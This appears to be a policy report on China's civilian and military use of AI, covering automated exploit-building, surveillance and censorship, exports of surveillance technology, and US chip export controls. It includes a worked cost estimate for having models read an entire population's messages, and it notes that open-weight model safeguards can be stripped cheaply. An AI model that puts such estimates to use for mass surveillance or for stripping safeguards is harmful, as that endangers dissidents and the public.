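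By 2026 AI could automate much of the work of hacking. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) without human help. The developer described the model as comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites this finding in its joint report with the House select committee on China, and adds that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body, rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. Anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

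In June 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) assessed systems from seven Chinese developers and judged that they could already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. In November, researchers at universities in Finland and China reported that Chinese models had helped them find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). The House committees also point to break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. Whoever was responsible, the tools were free to anyone, including state hackers.

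Claims from Chinese companies need more caution. According to Insurance Journal (2026), 360 says that AI has become the "core engine" of its search for flaws. It credits its AI agent with finding, within minutes, a critical flaw in Microsoft Office that had gone unnoticed for about eight years. But SecurityWeek noted that 360 also claimed credit for a Windows flaw that Microsoft credits to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. The security researcher Eugenio Benincasa told SecurityWeek that 360's system appeared to speed up separate stages of the work and did not match Mythos. 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, conceded a gap of 20–30% in the basic ability of Chinese models, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*. He sought to make up for it by building a system that runs around the clock and makes fewer mistakes.

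No public source ties a Chinese frontier model to a particular PLA operation. The House committees found a July notice for a military cyber range that would use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", but they identified no live use. The notice may belong to the same project as the Anhui request. The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

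### Who hears about a flaw first

China's disclosure rules give the state unusual access to the software flaws its civilian researchers find. Since 2021, organisations doing business in China have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them, according to Duo Security's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China*. Binary Defense, a security company, says researchers may not pass details to anyone abroad except the maker of the affected product. The maker can still repair the flaw, but the government will usually know about it before a fix is ready.

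How much this is worth to hackers depends on the number of reports and the speed of repair:

**Unfixed flaws known to the state = flaws reported per year × days from report to fix ÷ 365**

Suppose Chinese researchers report 100 serious flaws a year in foreign software, and the software's makers release a fix 60 days after each discovery. The ministry learns of each flaw after two days, 58 days before the fix, so at any time it knows of about 16 unfixed flaws. If AI raises the number of reports to 1,000 a year, the ministry knows of about 159. If the makers also use AI and cut their repair time to 12 days, that number falls to about 27.

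The rules require reports to the industry ministry, not the PLA, so the military benefit also depends on what the ministry passes on and how quickly. The government can't require reports of flaws that foreigners find outside China, so the share it receives may shrink as American models find more of the world's flaws. Still, *AI vulnerability scanning* reports Benincasa's view that the rules may matter more than how 360's technology compares with Mythos. This seems right, because a second-rate system whose findings all go to the state could be more useful to state hackers than a better one whose findings go only to the software's maker.

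The journalist Chang Che argues that AI could turn this arrangement into a weakness, according to a summary by the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA (2026). In Che's view, states gained by collecting flaws when they were scarce, but now that models find them in large numbers, the advantage goes to the country that repairs its systems fastest. Che thinks China's centralised system is worse at this. The main evidence is the response to a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, which researchers at a Californian company found with an OpenAI model in August 2026. A week after the flaw became public, operators in the United States had fixed more than a quarter of their exposed services, while operators in China had fixed only 4%.

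One flaw is little evidence of a national weakness, and a country that defends badly can still attack well. But the comparison matters because China is putting AI into its hospitals, factories and ministries, and each new system is one more to repair. China's leaders are worried about this. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China. By then the US government had been working for months to give its agencies a version of Mythos, so both countries have a route from civilian laboratories to state users.

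### What wide deployment adds to one good model

The PLA could have downloaded DeepSeek's published models even if almost nobody in China had used them. Civilian deployment therefore matters to the military only through what it provides beyond the models' parameters.

Finished products are the best-documented benefit the Chinese military gets from civilian AI. A unit that wants translation software in three months needs a supplier that already sells it, and military contracts alone would not keep many such suppliers in business. The private companies in CSET's sample won about three contracts each, worth less than $400,000 a year per company at the average price, which is enough for a handful of engineers. Civilian customers pay for the rest of the staff and find many of the faults before the military uses the product.

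Civilian AI helps the Chinese military most where military work resembles civilian work, as in translation, medical records, software development and the control of small drones. It helps much less with recognising a submarine from its sound, because no civilian firm has a large collection of such recordings or a customer who would notice the errors. The navy therefore has to supply both the data and the testing.

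Trained people may matter more to the PLA than products, though the evidence is poor. A military unit that uses a model needs someone who can install it on an isolated network, keep it running on Huawei chips and adapt it to the unit's documents without the developer's help. A country where thousands of firms do this work has many more people to recruit or call up. The Russian army lacked this advantage in electrical work before 1914. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI engineers move from Chinese companies into the PLA or its contractors. Much civilian adoption is also still shallow, so fewer people may have real experience than one would expect from the usage figures.

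Spare capacity would matter mainly in a war or a crisis. If Beijing took over 5% of China's mid-2026 AI computing capacity, it would have the equivalent of about 110,000 H100s, nearly 7,000 times what the laboratory asked for in May 2025. The PLA would have no reason to buy that many chips in peacetime, but civilian firms pay for them and keep them running. Taking them over could disrupt hospitals, banks and weapons factories, which might by then depend on the same machines.

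The PLA could not use all of this capacity freely. It wants its models on networks with no outside connection, and moving secret work into a commercial data centre would mean cutting the building off from the internet and vetting its staff, which could take weeks. Hacking is better suited to civilian data centres than most military work. Much of the world's software is public or on sale, so searching it for flaws requires little secret information, and operators can divide the search among as many copies of a model as their chips can run. In cyber operations, running more AI therefore increases a country's military capability fairly directly.

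Civilian AI helps the PLA least with commanding forces in battle. Chinese strategists distrust the PLA's chain of command, as Bresnick notes, and hope that AI will help its officers decide faster and better. Testing whether the AI's advice is any good requires combat records, but China has not fought a large war since 1979, and civilian use will not produce them.

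## How deployed AI changes surveillance and political control

Chinese police have more records of ordinary life than their officers could ever read, and language models can do much of that reading. Most of the people in those records live in China, so the link to another country's security is less obvious than it is for weapons or hacking. That link depends partly on how much the models add to a surveillance system that already worked without them.

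### From a message to a police visit

A surveillance system collects data, turns it into searchable text, flags whatever looks important, links each person's records, and gives officers something to act on.

Collecting data stopped being the main difficulty in surveillance years ago. China launched Skynet, a national programme for cameras in public places, in 2011. *The party's AI*, a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reports an estimate that it has 600 million cameras (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025). Police forces added phone trackers and biometric databases during the 2010s, and chat app companies already hold their users' messages.

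The next step is to transcribe speech and translate it where necessary. Software has long done this for the big languages, but human speakers are still needed for smaller ones, and Chinese companies advertise for content reviewers who read Tibetan and Uyghur. Commercial models such as DeepSeek's handle these languages badly, because 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans are too small a market to justify the expense. The state therefore pays for the work itself, and in 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that builds models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. One of the laboratory's stated aims is a platform for "public-opinion prevention and control".

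Human labour was the main limit on flagging. A keyword filter can search billions of messages for a banned phrase, but it misses irony, new slang and plans to meet that avoid the listed words. It also catches many innocent messages, so people had to read the results. A language model can read every message in context and briefly explain why it flagged one. Facial recognition similarly changed camera surveillance in the 2010s, when police no longer needed someone watching a screen to find a known face in a crowd.

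An officer who wanted a full picture of someone used to have to request files from several offices and read them all. A model can summarise documents in different formats and pull out names, dates and addresses. In March 2025, Fujian province's prison administration said it was using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of inmates from their communications, family backgrounds and risk reports. Mistakes in combining records can do a lot of harm. Early versions of a police platform in Xinjiang wrongly labelled some people "high risk", and officers had orders to follow the platform without question.

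Software can delete a post or issue a parking fine by itself, but arrests and home visits still require police. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had matched a man in the street to a known fugitive and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. After the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, police traced even participants who had covered their faces and warned them at home.

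Anthropic argues in its *2028* paper that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers and that powerful AI may end this dependence. That seems right for the staff who read communications and handle records, but premature for the officers who make arrests. Better information could still let a smaller force do the same work, because officers would make fewer wasted visits.

### What it would cost to read everyone's messages

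Suppose a government had a model read 10,000 tokens a day, roughly 7,500 English words, for each of China's 1.4 billion people:

**1.4 billion people × 10,000 tokens = 14 trillion tokens a day**

That is under 3% of the 500 trillion tokens a day reported for China in June 2026. In April, DeepSeek charged one yuan per million input tokens for V4-Flash. At that price, the reading would cost 14 million yuan a day, or about 5 billion yuan ($700 million) a year. Having the model also write a 50-token note on every person every day would add only about 1% to the cost.

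Human readers could not do this. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours can read the daily text of 16 people, so the government would need nearly 90 million full-time readers. At 3,000 yuan a month, the bottom of the usual pay range for Chinese content reviewers, their wages would total more than 3 trillion yuan a year, about 600 times the cost of the model.

This is only an illustration, and no public evidence suggests that anyone in China reads all private messages this way. It assumes the text is already in one place and one reading by a small model is enough. It leaves out video, which is far more expensive. The table assumes a model uses 250 tokens for each picture.

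| Task | Tokens a day | Compared with China's June 2026 total |
|---|---|---|
| Read everyone's text once | 14 trillion | 3% |
| Read it three times, to translate, flag and update profiles | 42 trillion | 8% |
| Describe one picture a minute from 600 million cameras | 216 trillion | 43% |
| Describe one picture a second from 600 million cameras | 13 quadrillion | 26 times |

Police would therefore keep using small, specialised vision programs for most footage and save language models for the few clips those programs pick out. Reading the text with a larger model would also take more computing power. At the rate SemiAnalysis measured for DeepSeek's R1, processing 14 trillion tokens a day would require about 117,000 H200 chips running around the clock, or roughly 5% of China's mid-2026 AI computing capacity. The true figure would probably be lower, since flagging text requires little output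 from the model.

The largest omission is the work of following up on flags. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, it would raise 1.4 million false alarms. Checking them at half an hour each would occupy 87,500 officers full time. Even if 10,000 people were planning a protest that day and the model flagged them all, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

An efficient police force would concentrate on people it already distrusts, such as known dissidents, petitioners and some ethnic minorities. This would take a small fraction of 14 trillion tokens, so chip controls might not affect surveillance at all.

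### What police, courts and censors use

ASPI's researchers used procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and their own tests of Chinese models. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the study, but much of the detail comes from Chinese agencies describing their own systems. Like the PLA's procurement notices, these descriptions are weak evidence of how well the systems work.

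Shanghai's Pudong district has one of the best-documented systems, a "City Brain" that tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to waste violations. By 2021 it was linked to at least 290,000 cameras. In 2023 one of the district's towns ordered a platform, to be built by Baidu, that would spot illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when crowds gathered. The town did not specify in its document which crowds would warrant an alarm. Because the same equipment serves both refuse collection and political control, outsiders have difficulty separating the two.

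Pudong has not said how it uses language models, but other places have. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its City Brain had added DeepSeek's R1 to help process data. That same month, police in Weiyuan County, Gansu province, said their DeepSeek platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features. Ryan and colleagues found many similar police announcements from 2025, but judged that generative AI was still at a relatively early stage in these systems.

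The evidence on police use of DeepSeek is thinner than the evidence on the army. The Jamestown Foundation counted only the PLA's tenders, and its account of policing relies mostly on articles in Chinese police and security journals. Those articles describe models that analyse faces and crowds in video, combine case data and draft incident reports. The foundation concluded that most of these uses were pilots, that police mainly used DeepSeek for paperwork, and that local forces still depended heavily on manpower. It cites Minxin Pei's 2024 book *The Sentinel State*, which came out before DeepSeek was widely adopted and so can support only the point about manpower. Police forces may since have moved well beyond pilots, but the published evidence does not show whether they have.

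Prosecutors seem to have gone further. Shanghai's "206 System", built by the voice-recognition company iFlyTek, has combined data from police, prosecutors and courts since 2019. Two academics with inside access found that decisions on arrest and bail drew on more than 50 variables, including a suspect's job, assets and credit history. Defendants learned what the system recommended but not how it worked. Anhui province says its iFlyTek system, launched in April 2025, has cut prosecutors' case-review time by 50–70%.

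AI can speed up criminal cases in China and give senior officials more control over junior ones, though it can hardly raise the conviction rate, which was already 99.7% in 2024. In Shanghai, a prosecutor who wants to drop a case when an AI model recommends prosecution has to explain why and send a form to a superior, so the software monitors prosecutors as well as suspects.

AI already does much of China's online censorship. Chinese law makes companies responsible for what their users post, so even small firms need a way to check it. Tencent and Baidu developed tools for their own platforms and now sell them to other companies. Baidu's software screens text, pictures, audio and live video, blocks what is clearly forbidden and sends doubtful cases to human reviewers, whose decisions help train the next version. Commercial customers thus help pay for a system of political control, much as they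 support the suppliers that sell AI to the PLA.

ASPI's sample of about 100 job advertisements from 2025 shows that employers still needed people to do what the software could not, such as recognising satire or guessing which story would become sensitive next. They wanted reviewers with "political acumen" and a feel for online trends. Most of the jobs were for new graduates and paid 3,000–6,000 yuan a month. Reviewers were also supposed to report the software's mistakes, which would help improve it and reduce the need for human review.

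### Does surveillance reduce unrest?

Most of this evidence concerns what agencies have bought. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition, an earlier kind of AI, helped the Chinese state control protest. They combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts, in which they identified about 28,000 between security agencies, including the police, and facial-recognition companies.

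The researchers first asked whether unrest led to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. To rule out the possibility that unrest happened in places that were about to buy more anyway, the researchers looked only at unrest they could predict from local weather. The effect was larger, at 0.35–0.38 standard deviations.

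Testing whether the purchases worked was harder because police buy the most AI where they expect unrest, so Beraja and colleagues again used the weather. In prefectures that had already bought a lot of police AI, weather that usually encourages protest led to less of it. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies did not have this effect, which suggests that the result is not simply due to local governments being richer or more modern.

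The study also supports the idea that surveillance AI replaces labour. Police agencies that bought more of it later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

The unrest figures come from news reports, which is a weakness. If places with more police AI also became better at keeping protests out of the news, the software would look more effective than it was. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors had generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that their own counts closely match those of Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster. They also do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. The 2022 lockdown protests are consistent with that view, since they took place despite years of investment in cameras.

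Nobody seems to have run a comparable test for language models. Their effect could be larger, because cameras mostly help police identify people who have already gathered, while models that read messages could find a plan beforehand. The effect could also be small if police already knew whom to watch.

### Why this concerns other states

If Beijing could contain public anger over casualties, sanctions or food prices, it could endure more in a conflict, and its opponents could not count on pressure from the Chinese public to end a war. This argument is plausible but hard to test, and there are reasons to doubt it. A secure government may have less need to stir up nationalism. Some scholars also think Beijing learns from local unrest where its officials are failing, so a state that prevents all protest may govern worse.

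There is better evidence that Chinese agencies pursue critics abroad. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". According to these reports, one province had 300 people working on these operations. The operators' methods included fake accounts, mass complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, and a false obituary for a living activist. Operators allegedly once posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident who apparently lived in the United States.

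The user described extensive use of AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, mostly with open-weight models run on local machines, and mentioned DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister, but the operation apparently went ahead without it. A refusal by one American company therefore does little to stop an operation that can use free models for the same work.

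The operations often achieved little. By the user's count, fewer than 150 of one unit's 50,000 posts on Western platforms got more than 300 shares or comments. But harassment can work without an audience, and the user claimed that some dissidents had stopped posting. OpenAI could not verify all of the user's claims, but it matched several, including one about a rare hashtag, to material online.

Other accounts wanted help with monitoring tools. Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project* describes users, allegedly working for a government client, who drafted plans for a "probe" to search X, Facebook, YouTube and other sites for political, ethnic and religious content. They did not use OpenAI's models for the monitoring itself. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably in China, that sought help designing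 such systems and also produced cartoons attacking American tariffs.

OpenAI has its own interests here. It competes with the developers of the Chinese models it names, and its *June 2026 Threat Report* warns of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". It also sees only how people use its own products, so these cases can't show how common such work is.

A tool that finds a dissident's posts on X can just as easily follow a foreign official's, so surveillance tools can also collect foreign intelligence. Zhang Huaping, a researcher at the Beijing Institute of Technology who had built opinion-monitoring systems for Xinjiang, said in 2021 that such systems would in future provide "multi-language intelligence services". Language models would also help with stolen data, because hackers who break into a telephone company can take far more messages than a team of translators could read. The cost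 calculation for China's population applies equally to a foreign one. It also applies to American agencies reading Chinese messages, so Beijing has a similar reason to worry.

### Do exported systems spread repression?

China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, according to Ryan and colleagues. Beraja and colleagues found that political control at home helps produce these exports. After a company won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it became three times as likely to start exporting, and within two years it had produced nearly 50% more software. Exporting was rare overall, with only 176 deals among 7,837 companies.

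Many of the sales are part of the Digital Silk Road, the technology branch of China's overseas infrastructure programme. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2024) describes it as a platform for advancing China's model of digital authoritarianism. Carrozza (2025), in *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road*, accepts that it may make authoritarian rule easier but thinks it also serves the wider aim of making developing countries dependent on Chinese technology. That dependence may matter more to the United States than how the buyers treat their citizens, because a government that relies on Chinese suppliers to run its police systems has a reason not to offend Beijing.

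In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding accepts that AI surveillance is a real concern but doubts that exports make other countries authoritarian. Ding says it is a big leap from Chinese success in AI to entrenched repression around the world, and quotes the internet-governance scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare this fear with the American hope in the 1990s that the internet would make China democratic. Both ideas assume that a technology brings a political system with it. The internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, so in their view a Chinese-style internet should not make a government repressive if it wasn't already.

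*Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?* (Mueller and Yoo, 2023) is about technical standards, not AI. It examines New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocol that Huawei proposed at a United Nations agency. Critics feared New IP would build censorship into the network. Mueller and Yoo point out that China already censored its internet effectively without it, and find a commercial motive equally plausible. Other governments blocked the proposal.

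Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz argue in *The Beijing Effect* that governments in emerging economies seek out Chinese systems and copy Chinese data rules for their own purposes, including development and control over their own data. If so, these governments' politics explain the spread of Chinese systems and rules at least as much as China's politics do.

Yoo and Mueller's argument does not rule out that exports can make an already repressive government better at repression. Anthropic says Chinese technology has helped autocrats in other countries do this by stifling dissent. In Uganda, for example, the government used Huawei's facial recognition to crack down on dissent after protests, and was exploring links between the system and its tax and immigration agencies, according to a news report summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). The cameras probably made protesters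 easier to find, though they did not make Uganda authoritarian, as its president had held power since 1986.

Surveillance systems also differ from internet standards in that police buy them to watch people, while a standard affects everyone who uses the network and leaves governments to decide what to do with it. Beraja and colleagues' results suggest that buying these systems can reduce protest where the state has the will and the staff to use them. Many buyers have weaker police forces and poorer records than China, so they may gain less.

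Ding's argument therefore holds up against the fear that Chinese AI will turn democracies into dictatorships, but it is much weaker against the fear that Chinese AI will help existing dictatorships last. Even in that second case, China is not the only supplier. The list of surveillance deals that Beraja and colleagues used includes an Israeli sale to Brazil's federal police and a German security system for a bridge linking Hong Kong, Macau and the mainland. A government that cannot buy from China can often buy elsewhere, and it can now use an open-weight model to read text.

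## What hardware controls restrict and how the rules have changed

Anyone in China can download an open-weight model, but the US government can limit the chips available to run it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets technical thresholds for AI chips, and a company needs a licence to export chips that exceed them to China. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses nearly all applications. Under case-by-case review, it may approve them, so a change in review policy can affect exports as much as a change in the thresholds.

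The rules also cover goods that never pass through the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and South Korean companies make much of the memory, but both depend on American machines and software. The US government claims authority over foreign products made with such technology under the foreign direct product rule.

### How a rule catches a chip

The main measure is total processing performance:

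**Processing score = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation**

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of about 15,800. It performs twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different format.

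A company could still get around a limit on the score by joining several small chips that each fall below it. Four chips that score 2,000 each have a combined score of 8,000. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip that has an area of 250 square millimetres and scores 2,000 has a density of 8.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) places a chip in the top band if its score is 4,800 or more, or if its score is 1,600 or more and its density is 5.92 or more. The four small chips fall into this band. A lower band, in which exporters must at least notify BIS, covers chips with a score of 2,400 or more and a density of 1.6 or more, or a score of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more.

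Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just below the lower band. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 2,368, which is 32 points under the limit. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. Its score is only 15% of the H100's, but its memory, which neither measure includes, is nearly a fifth faster.

The effect on deployment is easiest to see with one user and a model of 30 billion parameters, which fills 60 gigabytes in 16-bit form. At the chips' maximum speeds, the times would be:

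| Task | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a request of 1,000 tokens | 0.06 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Write an answer of 500 tokens | 9.0 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Total | 9.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |

The H20 finishes first because writing takes nearly all the time. With a request of 10,000 tokens it would be slower, taking 11.6 seconds against the H100's 9.6. It also loses its advantage when an operator serves many users together. If the users' stored records are ignored, the H20's processor becomes the limit at about 37 users and the H100's at about 295. Long texts favour the H20 again, since each user's record takes up memory and bandwidth, and the H20 has more of both. The H20 therefore served models well, but its advantage was smaller than one would expect from its memory figures.

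The table compares the Nvidia chips that matter most in the history of the rules.

| Chip | Processing score | Speed of links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence needed for China from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | October 2023 |
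| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Launch |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Launch |

### Memory, machines and contract production

Limits on finished chips would achieve little if Chinese companies could make equally good ones, so BIS also restricts what goes into making them.

High-bandwidth memory is the layer closest to deployment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted sales of this memory to China from December 2024, including memory made in South Korea. The restriction did not cover memory already attached to a processor. So for several months, Huawei could not legally buy the memory for its Ascend chips, but a Chinese data centre could buy an H20 with its memory attached.

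BIS has restricted chipmaking machines since October 2022. American companies need a licence to supply Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and so do American citizens and residents who help run or maintain the equipment. The machines need regular spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers. Losing this servicing could reduce a factory's output much sooner than a ban on new machines, which takes years to affect the supply of AI chips. The United States can't enforce all these restrictions alone, because the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, come from the Dutch company ASML.

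A Chinese company without its own factory can design a chip and pay a foreign foundry to make it. In October 2023 BIS listed two Chinese AI chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, and required foundries to get a licence before supplying them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. But an unlisted company can place the order instead. In 2024 investigators found parts made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend processors.

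The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry to presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. It can do so if, for example, the designer has approved status or a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).

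### From the A800 to the diffusion framework

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. Slower links hurt training most, because thousands of chips have to share their results constantly. Deployment continued almost as before, because each copy of a model that serves users needs far fewer chips. The rule was not much more effective at limiting training, since DeepSeek used H800s both to train V3 and to serve it.

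In October 2023, BIS dropped the link speed threshold and relied on score and density. The new rule covered the A800 and H800, the best chips Chinese companies could still legally buy for training and deployment. They then got the H20, which set them back much more in training than in deployment. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, so a Chinese company could no longer order H100s for an office in Singapore without a licence.

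It could still rent them there. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that giving a customer remote use of a computer is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Only the customer's data and the results cross a border. When BIS issued these opinions, few people imagined that a rented computer might do the work of thousands of employees.

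The Biden administration tried to address this in its last week with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes could not, and most of the rest faced national quotas. A country in the middle group could import chips with a combined performance score of 790 million by the end of 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, and trusted operators could import more. The framework would have made spare capacity scarcer in the countries where Chinese companies rent. It also restricted exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

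On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the framework, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS also warned in the announcement that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could itself break American rules. This warning targeted deployment more directly than any earlier measure, because it concerned people who run AI on Chinese hardware. American officials have few ways to enforce it inside China, but it might deter a data centre operator in Malaysia from using the chips.

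### The H20 ban and the opening for the H200

In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. For the first time, memory bandwidth alone could subject a processor to the licence requirement. The government cited the risk that the chips would be used in Chinese supercomputers and did not mention chatbots or factories. In practice, the requirement removed from the Chinese market a chip that was mainly useful for serving models.

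The ban lasted about three months. In July the administration told Nvidia it would grant licences to sell the chip, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip, so the reversal increased deployment in China less than Nvidia had hoped.

President Trump went much further in December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received 25% of the revenue. Chinese companies had been unable to buy the H100 legally since 2022. The H200 matches the H100's processing score, so it avoids most of the H20's disadvantage in training and in reading long requests.

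The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January. It moves chips to case-by-case review if they score under 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls just within the limits, with a score of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both. The rule sets a published limit on memory bandwidth that chip designers can build up to.

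An exporter has to meet several conditions before BIS will consider an application:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau, measured by processing score, stay at or below 50% of what US customers have received since its launch.
- No military, intelligence or weapons user will receive the chips or use them remotely.
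- The exporter names any remote users from China and seven other places, and describes how the buyer screens customers and guards the building.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment in the United States.

The testing condition also lets the government collect revenue. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government simultaneously raised tariffs on chips with the same specifications. A chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States for testing, so the government can collect its share as import duty.

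The 50% cap is the only condition that limits how much AI China can run, and it is generous. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could receive 500,000. On the earlier assumptions for serving R1, China's H200s would support about 1.3 million AI workers and the American ones 2.6 million, a much narrower gap than the tenfold one Heim described. The overall gap would be wider because the United States would also have its Blackwell and Rubin chips. But the cap applies to each product separately and rises with American sales.

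One condition could cause problems for Chinese developers that rent chips. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that nobody will share the parameters of a model trained on them with users not named in the application unless BIS permits it. Read literally, this would stop a company from training a model on rented H200s in Shanghai and then releasing it as an open-weight model, since anyone, including the PLA, could download it.

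Oddly, the rule also gave a Chinese company case-by-case review if it wanted H200s in Shanghai, but kept the presumption of denial if it wanted them for a subsidiary in Singapore.

### Subsidiaries and rented chips

By early 2026 exporters had begun to ask whether that second restriction was still in force, because the diffusion framework had moved it into a new worldwide licence requirement and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had then said it would not enforce the framework's new requirements. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is, and has needed one since November 2023. This blocked unlicensed purchases of chips for deployment, but BIS told legitimate data centre operators that they could keep using and servicing the chips they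 had. Chinese companies could also still rent computing capacity from others.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the renting of advanced chips in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it filed on 16 November and published on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre abroad that supplies a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after it has received the chips. BIS reviews applications case by case.

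Two press accounts differ from the text of the rule. The rule applies to customers headquartered in an embargoed country, even if the data centre is elsewhere, such as in Norway. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, places the affected data centres in the embargoed countries themselves. The rule took effect on publication, but data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule itself takes effect in 90 days.

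A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The requirement applies regardless of who will use the chips, so it covers a Malaysian hospital as well as a data centre with Chinese tenants. BIS also made it harder for some foreign chip designers to overcome the foundry presumption, and it formally removed the diffusion framework.

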